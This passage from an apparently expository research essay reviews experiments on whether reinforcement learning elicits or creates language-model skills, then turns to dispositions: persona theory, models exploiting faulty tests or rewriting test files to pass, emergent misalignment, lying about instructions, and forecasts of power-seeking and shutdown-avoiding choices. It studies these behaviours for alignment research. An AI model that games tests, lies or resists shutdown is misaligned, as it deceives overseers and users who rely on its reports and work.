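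Real errors are not independent, and this can change the prediction a lot. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten steps that are each right on 90% of problems. If the errors were independent, the model would solve 35% of the problems. It would solve 90% if all the errors fell on the same problems, and none if each step failed on a different tenth of them.

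Researchers can tell whether a model has improved at individual steps or at combining them by testing the steps separately and comparing its score on whole problems with the score its accuracy on the steps would predict. They can also ask the model for one step at a time and have a program pass each answer to the next step, so the model doesn't have to combine them. Shin and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-2B after fine-tuning it on 119 single text-processing Bash commands. The model was right 5.2% of the time when it was asked for a whole pipeline of two to six commands, and 94.9% of the time when it was asked for each command separately and a program joined the answers. It could usually write the individual commands, but it answered about 70% of the multi-step instructions with only one.

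### Teaching the parts first

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on composition in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 string functions, including the two above, and gave them meaningless names so that a model couldn't infer their behavior from the names. To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions, they gave it the definitions, had it work out the output of one function at a time, and kept the correct solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on those solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function did.

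Next they split the functions into two groups. They trained the model with GRPO on problems from one group, rewarding only a correct final string, and tested it on compositions of functions from the other. One copy of the model was trained only on single functions and another only on compositions of depth 2.

The copy that practiced single functions reached about 90% on them. If it could combine steps and its errors were independent, it should have scored about 81% at depth 2 and 73% at depth 3. It stayed below 25% at depth 2 and near zero at depth 3 and beyond, so it must have been failing to combine steps that it could usually do individually.

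The copy that practiced depth 2 scored 64% on new problems of that depth. It also improved on deeper problems, from about 5% to nearly 30% at depth 3 and from about 1% to 15% at depth 4. These scores are still well below what its depth-2 score predicts, since 64% over two steps corresponds to 80% per step, which would give 51% at depth 3. The model may have lost track of longer chains, or the functions may have been harder to apply to the strings that earlier functions produced.

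Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort the responses to depth-3 problems by type of mistake. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the responses failed to address the composition, for example by analyzing only one function, and more than a third got the nesting of the functions wrong. Training on single functions hardly changed this. After training at depth 2, every response addressed the composition, and the most common mistake was to get one of the functions wrong. This is better evidence than the scores alone that the model improved at combining functions, because working out each function more accurately would not stop it from leaving one out.

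The experiment also compared the trained and starting models by pass@k. At depths 1 and 2, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as in the results of Yue and colleagues. At depth 5, a model trained on a mixture of depths 1 and 2 led by about 4 points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested problems that the starting models could already solve with enough attempts. That explanation is plausible for easy benchmarks, but it doesn't account for why coverage often fell on hard ones.

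### Did the skill carry over to another task?

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines a few whole numbers into an expression that equals a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and a target of 13, one answer is 3 × 5 − 2. They first fine-tuned the model on the basic skills of both tasks and then applied reinforcement learning only to the string problems.

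| Training | Countdown with three numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Basic skills of both tasks | about 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | about 20% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on string problems of depths 1 and 2 | 35% |

On puzzles with four numbers, the last model solved about 6% and the other two solved almost none. A model that had learned to compose string functions but had no training in the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

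So practice on string compositions taught Llama something more general than particular pairs of functions, perhaps a habit of working through a problem in stages and keeping track of intermediate results. But Llama could have had that habit before the experiment began. Its pretraining data surely included a lot of code with nested functions, and it had already been instruction-tuned. Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned it on problems with only one function, which may have taught it to treat every problem as having one function. Shin and colleagues' Bash model made the same kind of mistake after the same kind of fine-tuning, and it is hard to believe that this model, a recent Qwen, had never learned to write a pipeline.

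If narrow fine-tuning had hidden the habit, reinforcement learning on compositions may only have brought it back. The pass@k results don't rule this out, because the right prompt might reveal the habit, as the password did for the password-locked models. A simple check would be to give the starting model a worked example that uses other functions and tell it to apply the inner function first, write down the result, and then apply the next one. If its scores at depth 3 rose to match those of the trained model, it already had the skill of combining functions.

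### A model with known pretraining

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, make a similar objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment. They avoided the problem by pretraining a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its pretraining data. Their task uses a grammar of 20 letters in which each letter can expand into certain strings, and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

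Reinforcement learning then gave the model a long string and rewarded it for contracting the string to the right single letter. Responses were limited to 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, a solution made of single contractions fits within the limit. At difficulty 2, it is one contraction too long, and each further level adds one more. To solve the harder problems, the model has to take shortcuts. Suppose the grammar allows ae to become c and bc to become a. The string bae can then become bc and then a. A model that goes straight from bae to a has merged two steps into what Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro. The model can also use a parallel contraction, which carries out two unrelated contractions at once. Neither kind of shortcut was in the pretraining data.

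Before reinforcement learning, with 1,024 attempts per problem, the model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. After training on difficulties 1 to 3, it solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. A program can check every step against the grammar, so the researchers could see how the model improved. At first it only got better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later still. By the end, most of the macros in the model's responses were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing shortcuts it had learned rather than finding one by chance each time.

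The reward didn't require the shortcuts to be valid. A model could write false contractions partway through a solution and still be rewarded for ending on the right letter, yet the trained model wrote few of them.

### Why imitating successes did worse

Both groups compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, as Li and Liu call for. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate its own responses that the checker accepts. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning on depth-2 problems reached only 15% at depth 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at depth 3. In the grammar task, rejection fine-tuning improved faster than reinforcement learning at first but then leveled off.

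Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference to what each method does with failures. Suppose that two of four responses to a problem succeed, and that a certain false contraction appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates both successes, including the false step. GRPO compares the two groups. In a group of G responses with n successes, if a feature appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the update favors or suppresses it according to the sign of

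k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Here that is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the false step less likely even though it once appeared in a correct solution. The formula ignores clipping and the KL penalty, but it fits the results. Rejection fine-tuning produced many new shortcuts, and a large share of them were false.

### What pretraining had to supply

The grammar experiment also shows that the atomic skills weren't enough on their own. The researchers varied how often pretraining chains contained contractions. When contractions were rare, later reinforcement learning never reliably produced macros or parallel contractions. To test whether the model had simply practiced contractions too little, they made another pretraining dataset with as many contractions as one of the successful versions but fewer in a row. The model pretrained on this data also failed to develop shortcuts reliably.

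The model therefore needed to have seen contractions follow one another before it could learn to merge them. This is a weaker requirement than having seen a macro, but a stronger one than having seen each contraction separately.

### From an artificial grammar to Boolean circuits

A macro in the grammar is a fixed string, so the small model could have memorized a list of rewarded shortcuts. To test whether RL could teach something more general, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false values with operations such as AND and OR. They replaced the operations' names with arbitrary symbols and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each symbol did and how to remove one operation at a time. They then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens, which was too short for the model to solve the harder problems without merging steps.

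After fine-tuning, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four higher difficulties with 16 attempts. A program checked every step of these solutions and found them all valid.

Some of the model's shortcuts worked as general rules. If ⊕ means "exactly one is true", then Y ⊕ Y is always false, so X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) simplifies to X. The model applied this rule correctly in 20 of 20 test circuits, with different variables each time. It also simplified X OR (Y ⊕ Y) to X in 7 of 9 cases, although no training problem had required that shortcut. But it simplified (X AND Y) OR X to X in none of 11 cases. The shortcuts it learned all replace part of a circuit with a constant, which this one does not. Qwen3 almost certainly saw this rule in ordinary notation during pretraining,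 so the failure suggests that the model wasn't just recalling Boolean algebra.

The results in both tasks depend on the length limit. With more tokens, the fine-tuned Qwen model could probably have solved many of the harder circuits one operation at a time. Reinforcement learning gave it a shorter method that let it reach the answers within 128 tokens.

### Must composed examples come first?

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic that wraps around at 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. A composed problem links several parts. For example, part 1 might be to find the number that makes 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1, and part 2 might be to find the number that makes 1 when added to that answer, which is 0.

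Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the model on single problems and gave only one of them two-part examples as well. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned the individual skills. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and conclude that reinforcement learning in their setting can extend a model's ability to combine skills but can't teach it from scratch.

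However, Yuan and colleagues' model practiced on the shallowest possible compositions, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model started at three to five parts. Suppose a model does every step perfectly but passes a result on to the next step correctly only 30% of the time. At depth 2 it has to pass on one result, so it succeeds 30% of the time, and a group of 16 responses almost always contains a success. At depth 5 it has to pass on four results, so it succeeds 0.8% of the time, and only about one group in eight contains a success. So the same model could learn to compose from the shallow problems but learn very little from the deep ones.

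A lack of rewards is probably not the whole explanation for the failure, though. Every answer is one of 11 symbols, so a guess is right about 9% of the time, and the same paper shows that rewarding lucky guesses may be useless. Some of its problems are easy to solve by working forward from a known number, while others ask for the starting number and are easier to solve by working backward. A model that had learned only the forward method got 10.7% on long backward problems before reinforcement learning and 11.0% afterward. At that rate, about 60% of its groups of 8 answers would have contained a correct one, but most of those correct answers were probably lucky, and rewarding them taught the model nothing. A model that had seen both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem and reached 95.7% overall. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on how often the model succeeds by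 actually carrying out the method.

### When the training problems are too deep

Shin and colleagues' string experiments show that some composed examples may not be enough either. They adapted Yuan and colleagues' task, using 21 functions, and trained a small network with 14 million parameters from scratch. Its training data contained 200,000 single-function problems and 200,000 problems of depth 2 that covered every possible pair of functions. When they then applied GRPO to problems of depth 5, the model never earned a reward, and its accuracy was still 0% after generating 80 million tokens.

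Errors on individual steps can't explain this. When a program prompted the same model for one function at a time and passed each result to the next step, 77% of the final traces were correct. This is close to the 76% that the arithmetic above predicts from the model's error rate of about 5% per step. But the model produced no correct solutions when given the whole problem. It had not been trained on any solution with more than two steps.

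Shin and colleagues then collected these step-by-step answers for 512 problems, kept the incorrect ones, and fine-tuned the model on them for 24 updates as a warmup before GRPO. Accuracy reached 19.2% after 40 million generated tokens, half of what the failed run had used. No stronger model supplied the answers, but the program specified which function to apply next, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone.

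The warmup mattered much less when the model already had some success. On Python problems that combined three functions, Qwen3.5-2B improved to 54.3% with GRPO alone. With the warmup, it reached 55.6% using half as many generated tokens.

### Skills practiced separately

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that practices two mathematical skills separately will combine them without being trained to. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 1,000 problems that used one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both. Accuracy on the separate skills often improved greatly. For example, it rose by nearly 70 points from 13% on counting the regions formed when a figure is rotated inside a polygon. Accuracy on the combined problems usually improved by a few points or not at all.

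This agrees with the failure of the model that Yuan and colleagues trained only on single functions. But *OMEGA* asks for a harder kind of combination. In one case, the model practiced finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of polynomials. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials would miss it. The problem requires recognizing that polynomials can have common factors just as integers do, and neither practiced skill includes that idea. Some of the separate skills also remained weak, with pattern matching rising only from 6% to 22%, so some of the failures may come from weak individual skills rather than from difficulty combining them.

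Some pairs of skills did transfer. For the two most successful pairs, accuracy on combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points, but the gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one. As in DELTA's bouncing-object tasks, skills seem to transfer without practice on combined problems when they are easy to combine.

### What decides the outcome

| Experiment | Composed examples before reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on | Result on composed problems |
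| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Single functions | Below 25% at depth 2, near zero beyond |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Depth 2 | 64% at depth 2, 27% at depth 3 |
| *OMEGA* | None in the experiment | Separate skills | Usually little or no gain, at best 15 points |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None in fine-tuning | Three to five parts | No gain |
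| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two parts | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| Shin and colleagues (strings) | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | 0% |
| Shin and colleagues (strings) | Depth 2, then 512 examples at depth 5 | Depth 5 | 19.2% |

Every clear success included practice on composed problems, but so did two of the failures. Yuan and colleagues' experiment succeeded without composed examples beforehand, while Shin and colleagues' first string run failed despite having them. The explanation that fits best is that the starting model must sometimes carry out a real composition at the depth on which it trains. Examples can make this happen, as can starting with shallower problems or using a model whose pretraining included similar sequences.

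These experiments can't prove that explanation, because they used different models and tasks. A good test would be to take Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model that had seen no composed examples and train it with reinforcement learning on two-part problems before longer ones. If it then learned the longer problems, composed examples would be helpful but not necessary. If it still failed, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning doesn't teach composition from scratch would be much stronger.

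### Is a new combination a creation?

Whether these combinations were already in the model depends on how one defines that. If a probability above zero is enough, all of them were.

If a solution counts as already available only when the model can produce it in a practical number of attempts, whether training elicited or created it depends on the problem's depth. Yuan and colleagues' starting model solved about 5% of depth-3 problems on single attempts, so much of the gain there is elicitation. At depth 5, the trained model solved many problems that the starting model had not solved in 1,024 attempts. That is creation at that budget, unless a better prompt would have produced the same solutions. In the grammar and circuit tasks, training created solutions that the model could reach in practice within the length limit. With a higher limit, the starting models might have reached some of the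 same answers by longer routes, but the valid shortcuts would still be a new method because the starting models almost never completed a hard problem with them.

If having the parts is enough, these are all cases of elicitation, because the researchers put the parts there before reinforcement learning began. But the amount of training needed to combine the parts also matters. Shin and colleagues' model needed only 24 updates on 512 examples before reinforcement learning could begin to improve it, which suggests that it was close to composing at depth 5. The grammar model learned macros from rewards alone and needed about 12,500 iterations before they became its main method, so it is hard to say that it already had this method.

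## What elicitation would let us predict about dispositions

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits behavior, someone who understood a pretrained model well might be able to predict how the trained model will tend to act, including whether it will lie or exploit faulty tests. The argument has three premises:

1. The base model could already produce, within a practical budget, everything the trained model does.
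2. A theory of pretraining can tell us which behaviors the base model can produce and how probable each one is.
3. Reward selects among those behaviors in a known way.

If all three are true, we could predict a model's dispositions by working out which behaviors pretraining made available and which of those earn the most reward.

The evidence that trained behavior was already accessible before RL comes mostly from pass@k, which measures correct answers, not motives or manner. To test whether this also holds for a disposition, researchers would have to grade responses for honesty or cheating in many different situations. Individual honest and dishonest acts are probably both accessible before RL, so knowing this doesn't tell us whether training will make the model honest or dishonest. To predict that, we would need to know how probable each behavior is at the start and how reward changes those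 probabilities.

### The pretrained model as a source of characters

The best-known theories of what pretraining makes available treat a pretrained model as a source of characters. To predict the next words of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to track what the people in it want and believe. Since 2022, writers on AI alignment have called such a model a simulator. In their view, it has no aims of its own but can continue a text in the voice of any person or fictional machine that might plausibly appear there.

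*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats getting useful work from a simulator as conditioning, or giving the model evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. It warns that asking for better work adds risk because it means conditioning on something less likely. Suppose that, before considering a text's quality, a model gives a one in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI wrote it. Humans write something this good once in a million tries, and a hostile AI would do so once in ten. Given the text's quality, the hostile AI is then ten times as likely as a human to be its author. The paper also allows that the model may be a deceptive agent rather than a predictor.

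Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to AI assistants. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then talk to. To predict how training on a response will change the Assistant, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. The less a model learns during reinforcement learning, the more of its behavior they expect the theory to explain, but they say that nobody understands well how far post-training is only elicitation.

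In the strictest version of this theory, fine-tuning is only conditioning, so the trained model is still a pure predictor with revised beliefs about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user promises to flip a coin and give the model a task it likes if it lands heads, or a harmful task if it lands tails. The model then continues the user's text, including the result of the flip. A pure predictor should give each side about half the probability, as the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically did. The post-trained version continued one such prompt with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and showed the same bias across many variants of the prompt. Post-training had changed the model's predictions about events outside the Assistant's own replies.

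Even if all the characters come from pretraining, something else may determine which one appears. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that switches characters until one holds the user's interest, and the system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts that training can select for qualities such as helpfulness fairly easily. But it argues that persona theory doesn't fully explain how AI behaves now or will behave in future, which makes it a risky basis for a safety plan. Marks and colleagues share some of this doubt, because they expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunity to develop aims that don't belong to any character. However, they had not noticed the theory becoming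 a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

Pretraining data also change between model generations, partly because of earlier models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those, and training reinforces the same explanation. The same can happen with character. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots seems to influence how current assistants behave, so a theory of what pretraining makes available has to cover the effects of earlier models too.

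### Different dispositions with the same reward

Even if a theory accurately listed the characters in a base model, reward might not distinguish between them. Marks and colleagues describe a model with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Either would earn full reward, but only the lying Alice is dishonest, and she might lie about other things as well.

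A commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* worries that training that rewards admirable statements could select a character who only displays virtue instead of one who cares about doing good. The two might act alike until a prompt showed the character that it had enormous power. In the commenter's view, a character who then behaved badly would have been misaligned all along, and the new situation would only have exposed it.

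The reweighting formula multiplies responses with equal rewards by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the sincere character starts at 3% and the insincere one at 1%, and training eliminates everything else, they end at 75% and 25%. Predicting this outcome requires knowing the original ratio, which is hard to measure if the two characters also act alike in the base model. And real training doesn't reliably preserve such ratios. The less common character could nearly disappear, as rare correct solutions sometimes do, or chance events early in training could favor it.

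### How a rare behavior takes over

A behavior that is very rare in the base model can become the trained model's usual behavior if it earns more than the alternatives. Suppose a model can complete programming tasks by honest work or by exploiting faults in the tests. The tasks are hard, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, while exploitation always earns 1.0. In a simple model of selection, each option begins with its probability p in the base model, and training gives it the weight

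p × exp(t × average reward)

where t measures how strongly training has selected for reward. It plays the role of 1/β in the reweighting formula. Dividing each weight by the total gives the new probabilities.

The ratio of exploitation to honest work grows by a factor of e^(0.7t), because the reward for exploitation is 0.7 higher. If exploitation starts at one in a thousand, honest work is 999 times as common, and the two become equally common when e^(0.7t) = 999, or t = 9.9. If exploitation starts at one in a million, this happens at t = 19.7.

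| Selection t | Exploitation, starting at one in a thousand | Exploitation, starting at one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 55% |

Two theories could both imply that exploitation is very rare in the base model and still lead to opposite predictions about a run that ends at t = 15, because every tenfold error in the starting rate moves the crossing point by 3.3. A theory of pretraining must therefore predict the rates of rare behaviors accurately, and ordinary testing measures those rates least well. Even 1,000 samples without an exploit would not rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

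The theory also needs accurate values for the rewards. If honest work earned 0.6 on average instead of 0.3, exploitation that started at one in a thousand would not become as common as honest work until t = 17.3. Honest work usually gets better during training, which narrows the difference in reward further.

The example assumes that training can only favor honest work as a whole, including the attempts that fail. The ideal reweighting formula acts on individual responses, so it would favor successful honest attempts and exploits equally. If exploits start at one in a thousand responses, successful honest attempts start out about 300 times as common, so exploits could never exceed about 0.33% of responses. The formula's estimate is closer to the truth when the model can learn what makes its honest attempts succeed. It probably can't on tasks far beyond its ability, so exploitation has the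 advantage on those tasks.

### Estimating rare behavior from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate behavior too rare to show up in an ordinary test. A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before deployment, after which it may answer billions. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behavior. They then looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

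Jones and colleagues' method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n when n is large, where p is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. Suppose the probability is 0.03% for the riskiest query in 100 and 1.8% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 8 to 4, and the line predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in n. This gives a probability of 13.5% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 37% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could then expect a larger set to contain one that often elicits the behavior.

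They tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, with queries about how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this test, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler statistical method. They also generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions for a particular use) and asked one model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

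These are real predictions, because Jones and colleagues fitted each line to a small set and checked it against a larger one. But the average error was a factor of 50. The same error in the starting rate of test exploitation would move the crossing point in the example above by 5.6, enough to reverse the prediction for many runs.

The method also estimates the behavior of a fixed model on more queries of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, and they extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, so a forecast for the base model would give only the starting rate. The method's focus on the riskiest queries is still useful here, because an average exploitation rate of one in a million could mean that one training task in 10,000 has a rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero.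 A group of 16 rollouts on that task would contain at least one exploit about 15% of the time, so training could quickly make the exploit common on that task and perhaps spread it to others.

### Training on a known mixture

Researchers need to know what the pretraining data contained to test whether that knowledge predicts what reinforcement learning selects. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own 150-million- and 1-billion-parameter models on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. The solutions are short Python programs in TinyGSM, code in a different style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary language in OpenMathInstruct2. Each set has distinctive formatting, so they could tell which one a response resembled. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct answers.

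In nearly every run, the model soon produced almost all its solutions in one of the formats from its pretraining data. An elicitation theory would predict this, but predicting which format the model would settle on was much harder.

| Model size and solution sets | Before reinforcement learning | Format that won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million; TinyGSM and 4 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM |
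| 150 million; TinyGSM and 8 copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 150 million; all three sets | Mixed formats | TinyGSM |
| 1 billion; all three sets | Ordinary language least common, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

The most common format lost in the first run, and the more accurate one lost in the second. The weighting rule from the test-exploitation example can't explain the second result, because under it a format that earns more reward always gains on one that earns less. The rule assumes each format's average reward stays fixed, but a model can get better at solving problems in a format as it trains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model settled on ordinary language because it had more capacity to answer correctly that way. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. To predict the winner,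 we would need to know how quickly the model would improve in each format, as well as how common and accurate each one was at the start.

The outcome also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. With a penalty ten times as strong, one of the smaller models kept some solutions in ordinary language, and its final accuracy on single attempts was about the same. Knowing the pretraining data and the reward would therefore not have been enough to predict how varied the model's solutions would be.

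Rewarding correct answers also changed a habit that had no bearing on correctness and that nobody had meant to reward. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first used both single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each program, but it settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. That kind may have happened to occur in more accurate solutions, or training may have amplified a small initial preference. A format is only a simple stand-in for a disposition, and dispositions such as honesty could be harder to predict because they have to hold across many kinds of task.

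### From the training prompts to other situations

The reweighting formula describes the best distribution of responses only for each prompt used in training. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one task can change its behavior on another that was never rewarded.

One example is emergent misalignment, in which language models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This surprised researchers because none of the training examples involved such ambitions. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person would be more likely than a competent and ethical assistant to insert vulnerabilities into someone's code without being asked, so each example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious.

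This effect could be strong. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would insert a vulnerability half the time, and a helpful one would do it by mistake 1% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%.

The same theory accounts for a method called inoculation prompting. When researchers changed the prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code and trained on the same programs, the model did not become broadly misaligned. In the calculation, a helpful programmer and a malicious one would both write insecure code on request, so the examples would favor neither and the probability of malice would stay at 1%. The same responses led to a different disposition when the prompts changed, which is a serious problem for any prediction based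 only on which responses training reinforces. This also supports the idea that pretraining shapes the outcome of later training, because the model presumably learned from pretraining what it means to write insecure code with or without permission.

There is also internal evidence from GPT-4o. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which a feature became more active when fine-tuning made the model broadly misaligned. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening the feature made misaligned behavior more common, and weakening it had the opposite effect. So at least in this case, narrow training seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned.

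But the theory explained emergent misalignment after researchers had found it, and it could have explained other outcomes. Careless programmers also write insecure code, so if the models had only become sloppy, one could say that training had selected a careless character. To predict the actual result, someone would have needed to know how strongly the model associated insecure code with malice and with carelessness. The theory does make some predictions. For example, a developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training the assistant to falsely claim ignorance will make it more willing to lie in general. They offer this as advice to developers and don't report an experiment that tests it.

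The insecure-code experiments trained models on fixed examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the grading. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, reported some misalignment of this kind outside a production setting in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Reward hacking directly increases reward on the training tasks, so the reweighting formula can explain why it grows there, but not why misalignment appears elsewhere. Persona theory can explain this, since a character who cheats on tests may well be dishonest in other ways. It also predicts that misalignment will spread less if the training prompt permits the exploit, because using an exploit with permission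 is weaker evidence of bad character.

### Changing the pretrained model's dispositions

If pretraining supplies the characters, changing what a model reads about AI should change how it acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by pretraining four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version used ordinary web text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the data. In one version, these documents described AIs that acted badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other, AIs that acted well.

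The researchers then gave each base model thousands of short scenarios about matters such as deception and avoiding shutdown, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in one set of questions. The researchers wrote no documents for a second set, in order to see whether the effect would generalize. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

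| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Questions without related documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis that descriptions of AI are self-fulfilling, and the base models mostly behaved as it predicts. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to the second set of questions, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't. The hypothesis predicted the direction of the changes but not their size, and it gave no reason to expect that adding good examples would work so much better than removing bad ones.

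All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. When the system prompt called for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. So the effect of this difference in pretraining lasted through substantial further training.

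After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI was unexpectedly less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behavior early on may make that behavior easier for later training to target, but this is another explanation after the fact. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training. This did not happen in the main experiment, but it did in some runs where the researchers added the documents later.

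Adding the positive documents only in the last 1% of base-model training used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as including them throughout, and the misalignment rate after post-training was nearly as low (15.2%, compared with 13.2%). A theory of pretraining would therefore have to account for the order of the training data as well as its content.

These results come from choices between two written options, made by fairly small models that the researchers trained once each. They show which action a model predicts an AI assistant will take, and a model that could use tools over a long task might act differently. None of the models went through RLVR, so the study can't show whether the improvement would survive long training in which exploiting a test received more reward than honest work. One reason to doubt that it would is that Tice and colleagues found their positive documents did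 not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

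## What creation would leave unpredictable

If reinforcement learning creates behavior, one could argue that nobody can predict a trained model's dispositions. A theory of the base model describes only what that model can practically do. It doesn't cover what training adds, so the only way to find out how the trained model will act is to train it and observe its behavior.

This argument wrongly assumes that a new skill always brings a new disposition, and that nobody can predict behavior a model isn't yet capable of. AlphaZero is a counterexample to the second assumption. No study of its random starting weights would have revealed an ability to play chess well, but anyone who knew the reward could have predicted that it would play to win if training worked.

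### Skills and dispositions can change separately

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight instruction-tuned models on Countdown puzzles posed as small programming tasks. The model filled in an expression in one Python file, and a second file tested it. The model could edit both files, so it could also earn the reward without solving the puzzle, either by changing the target to a number it could reach or by rewriting the test to always pass.

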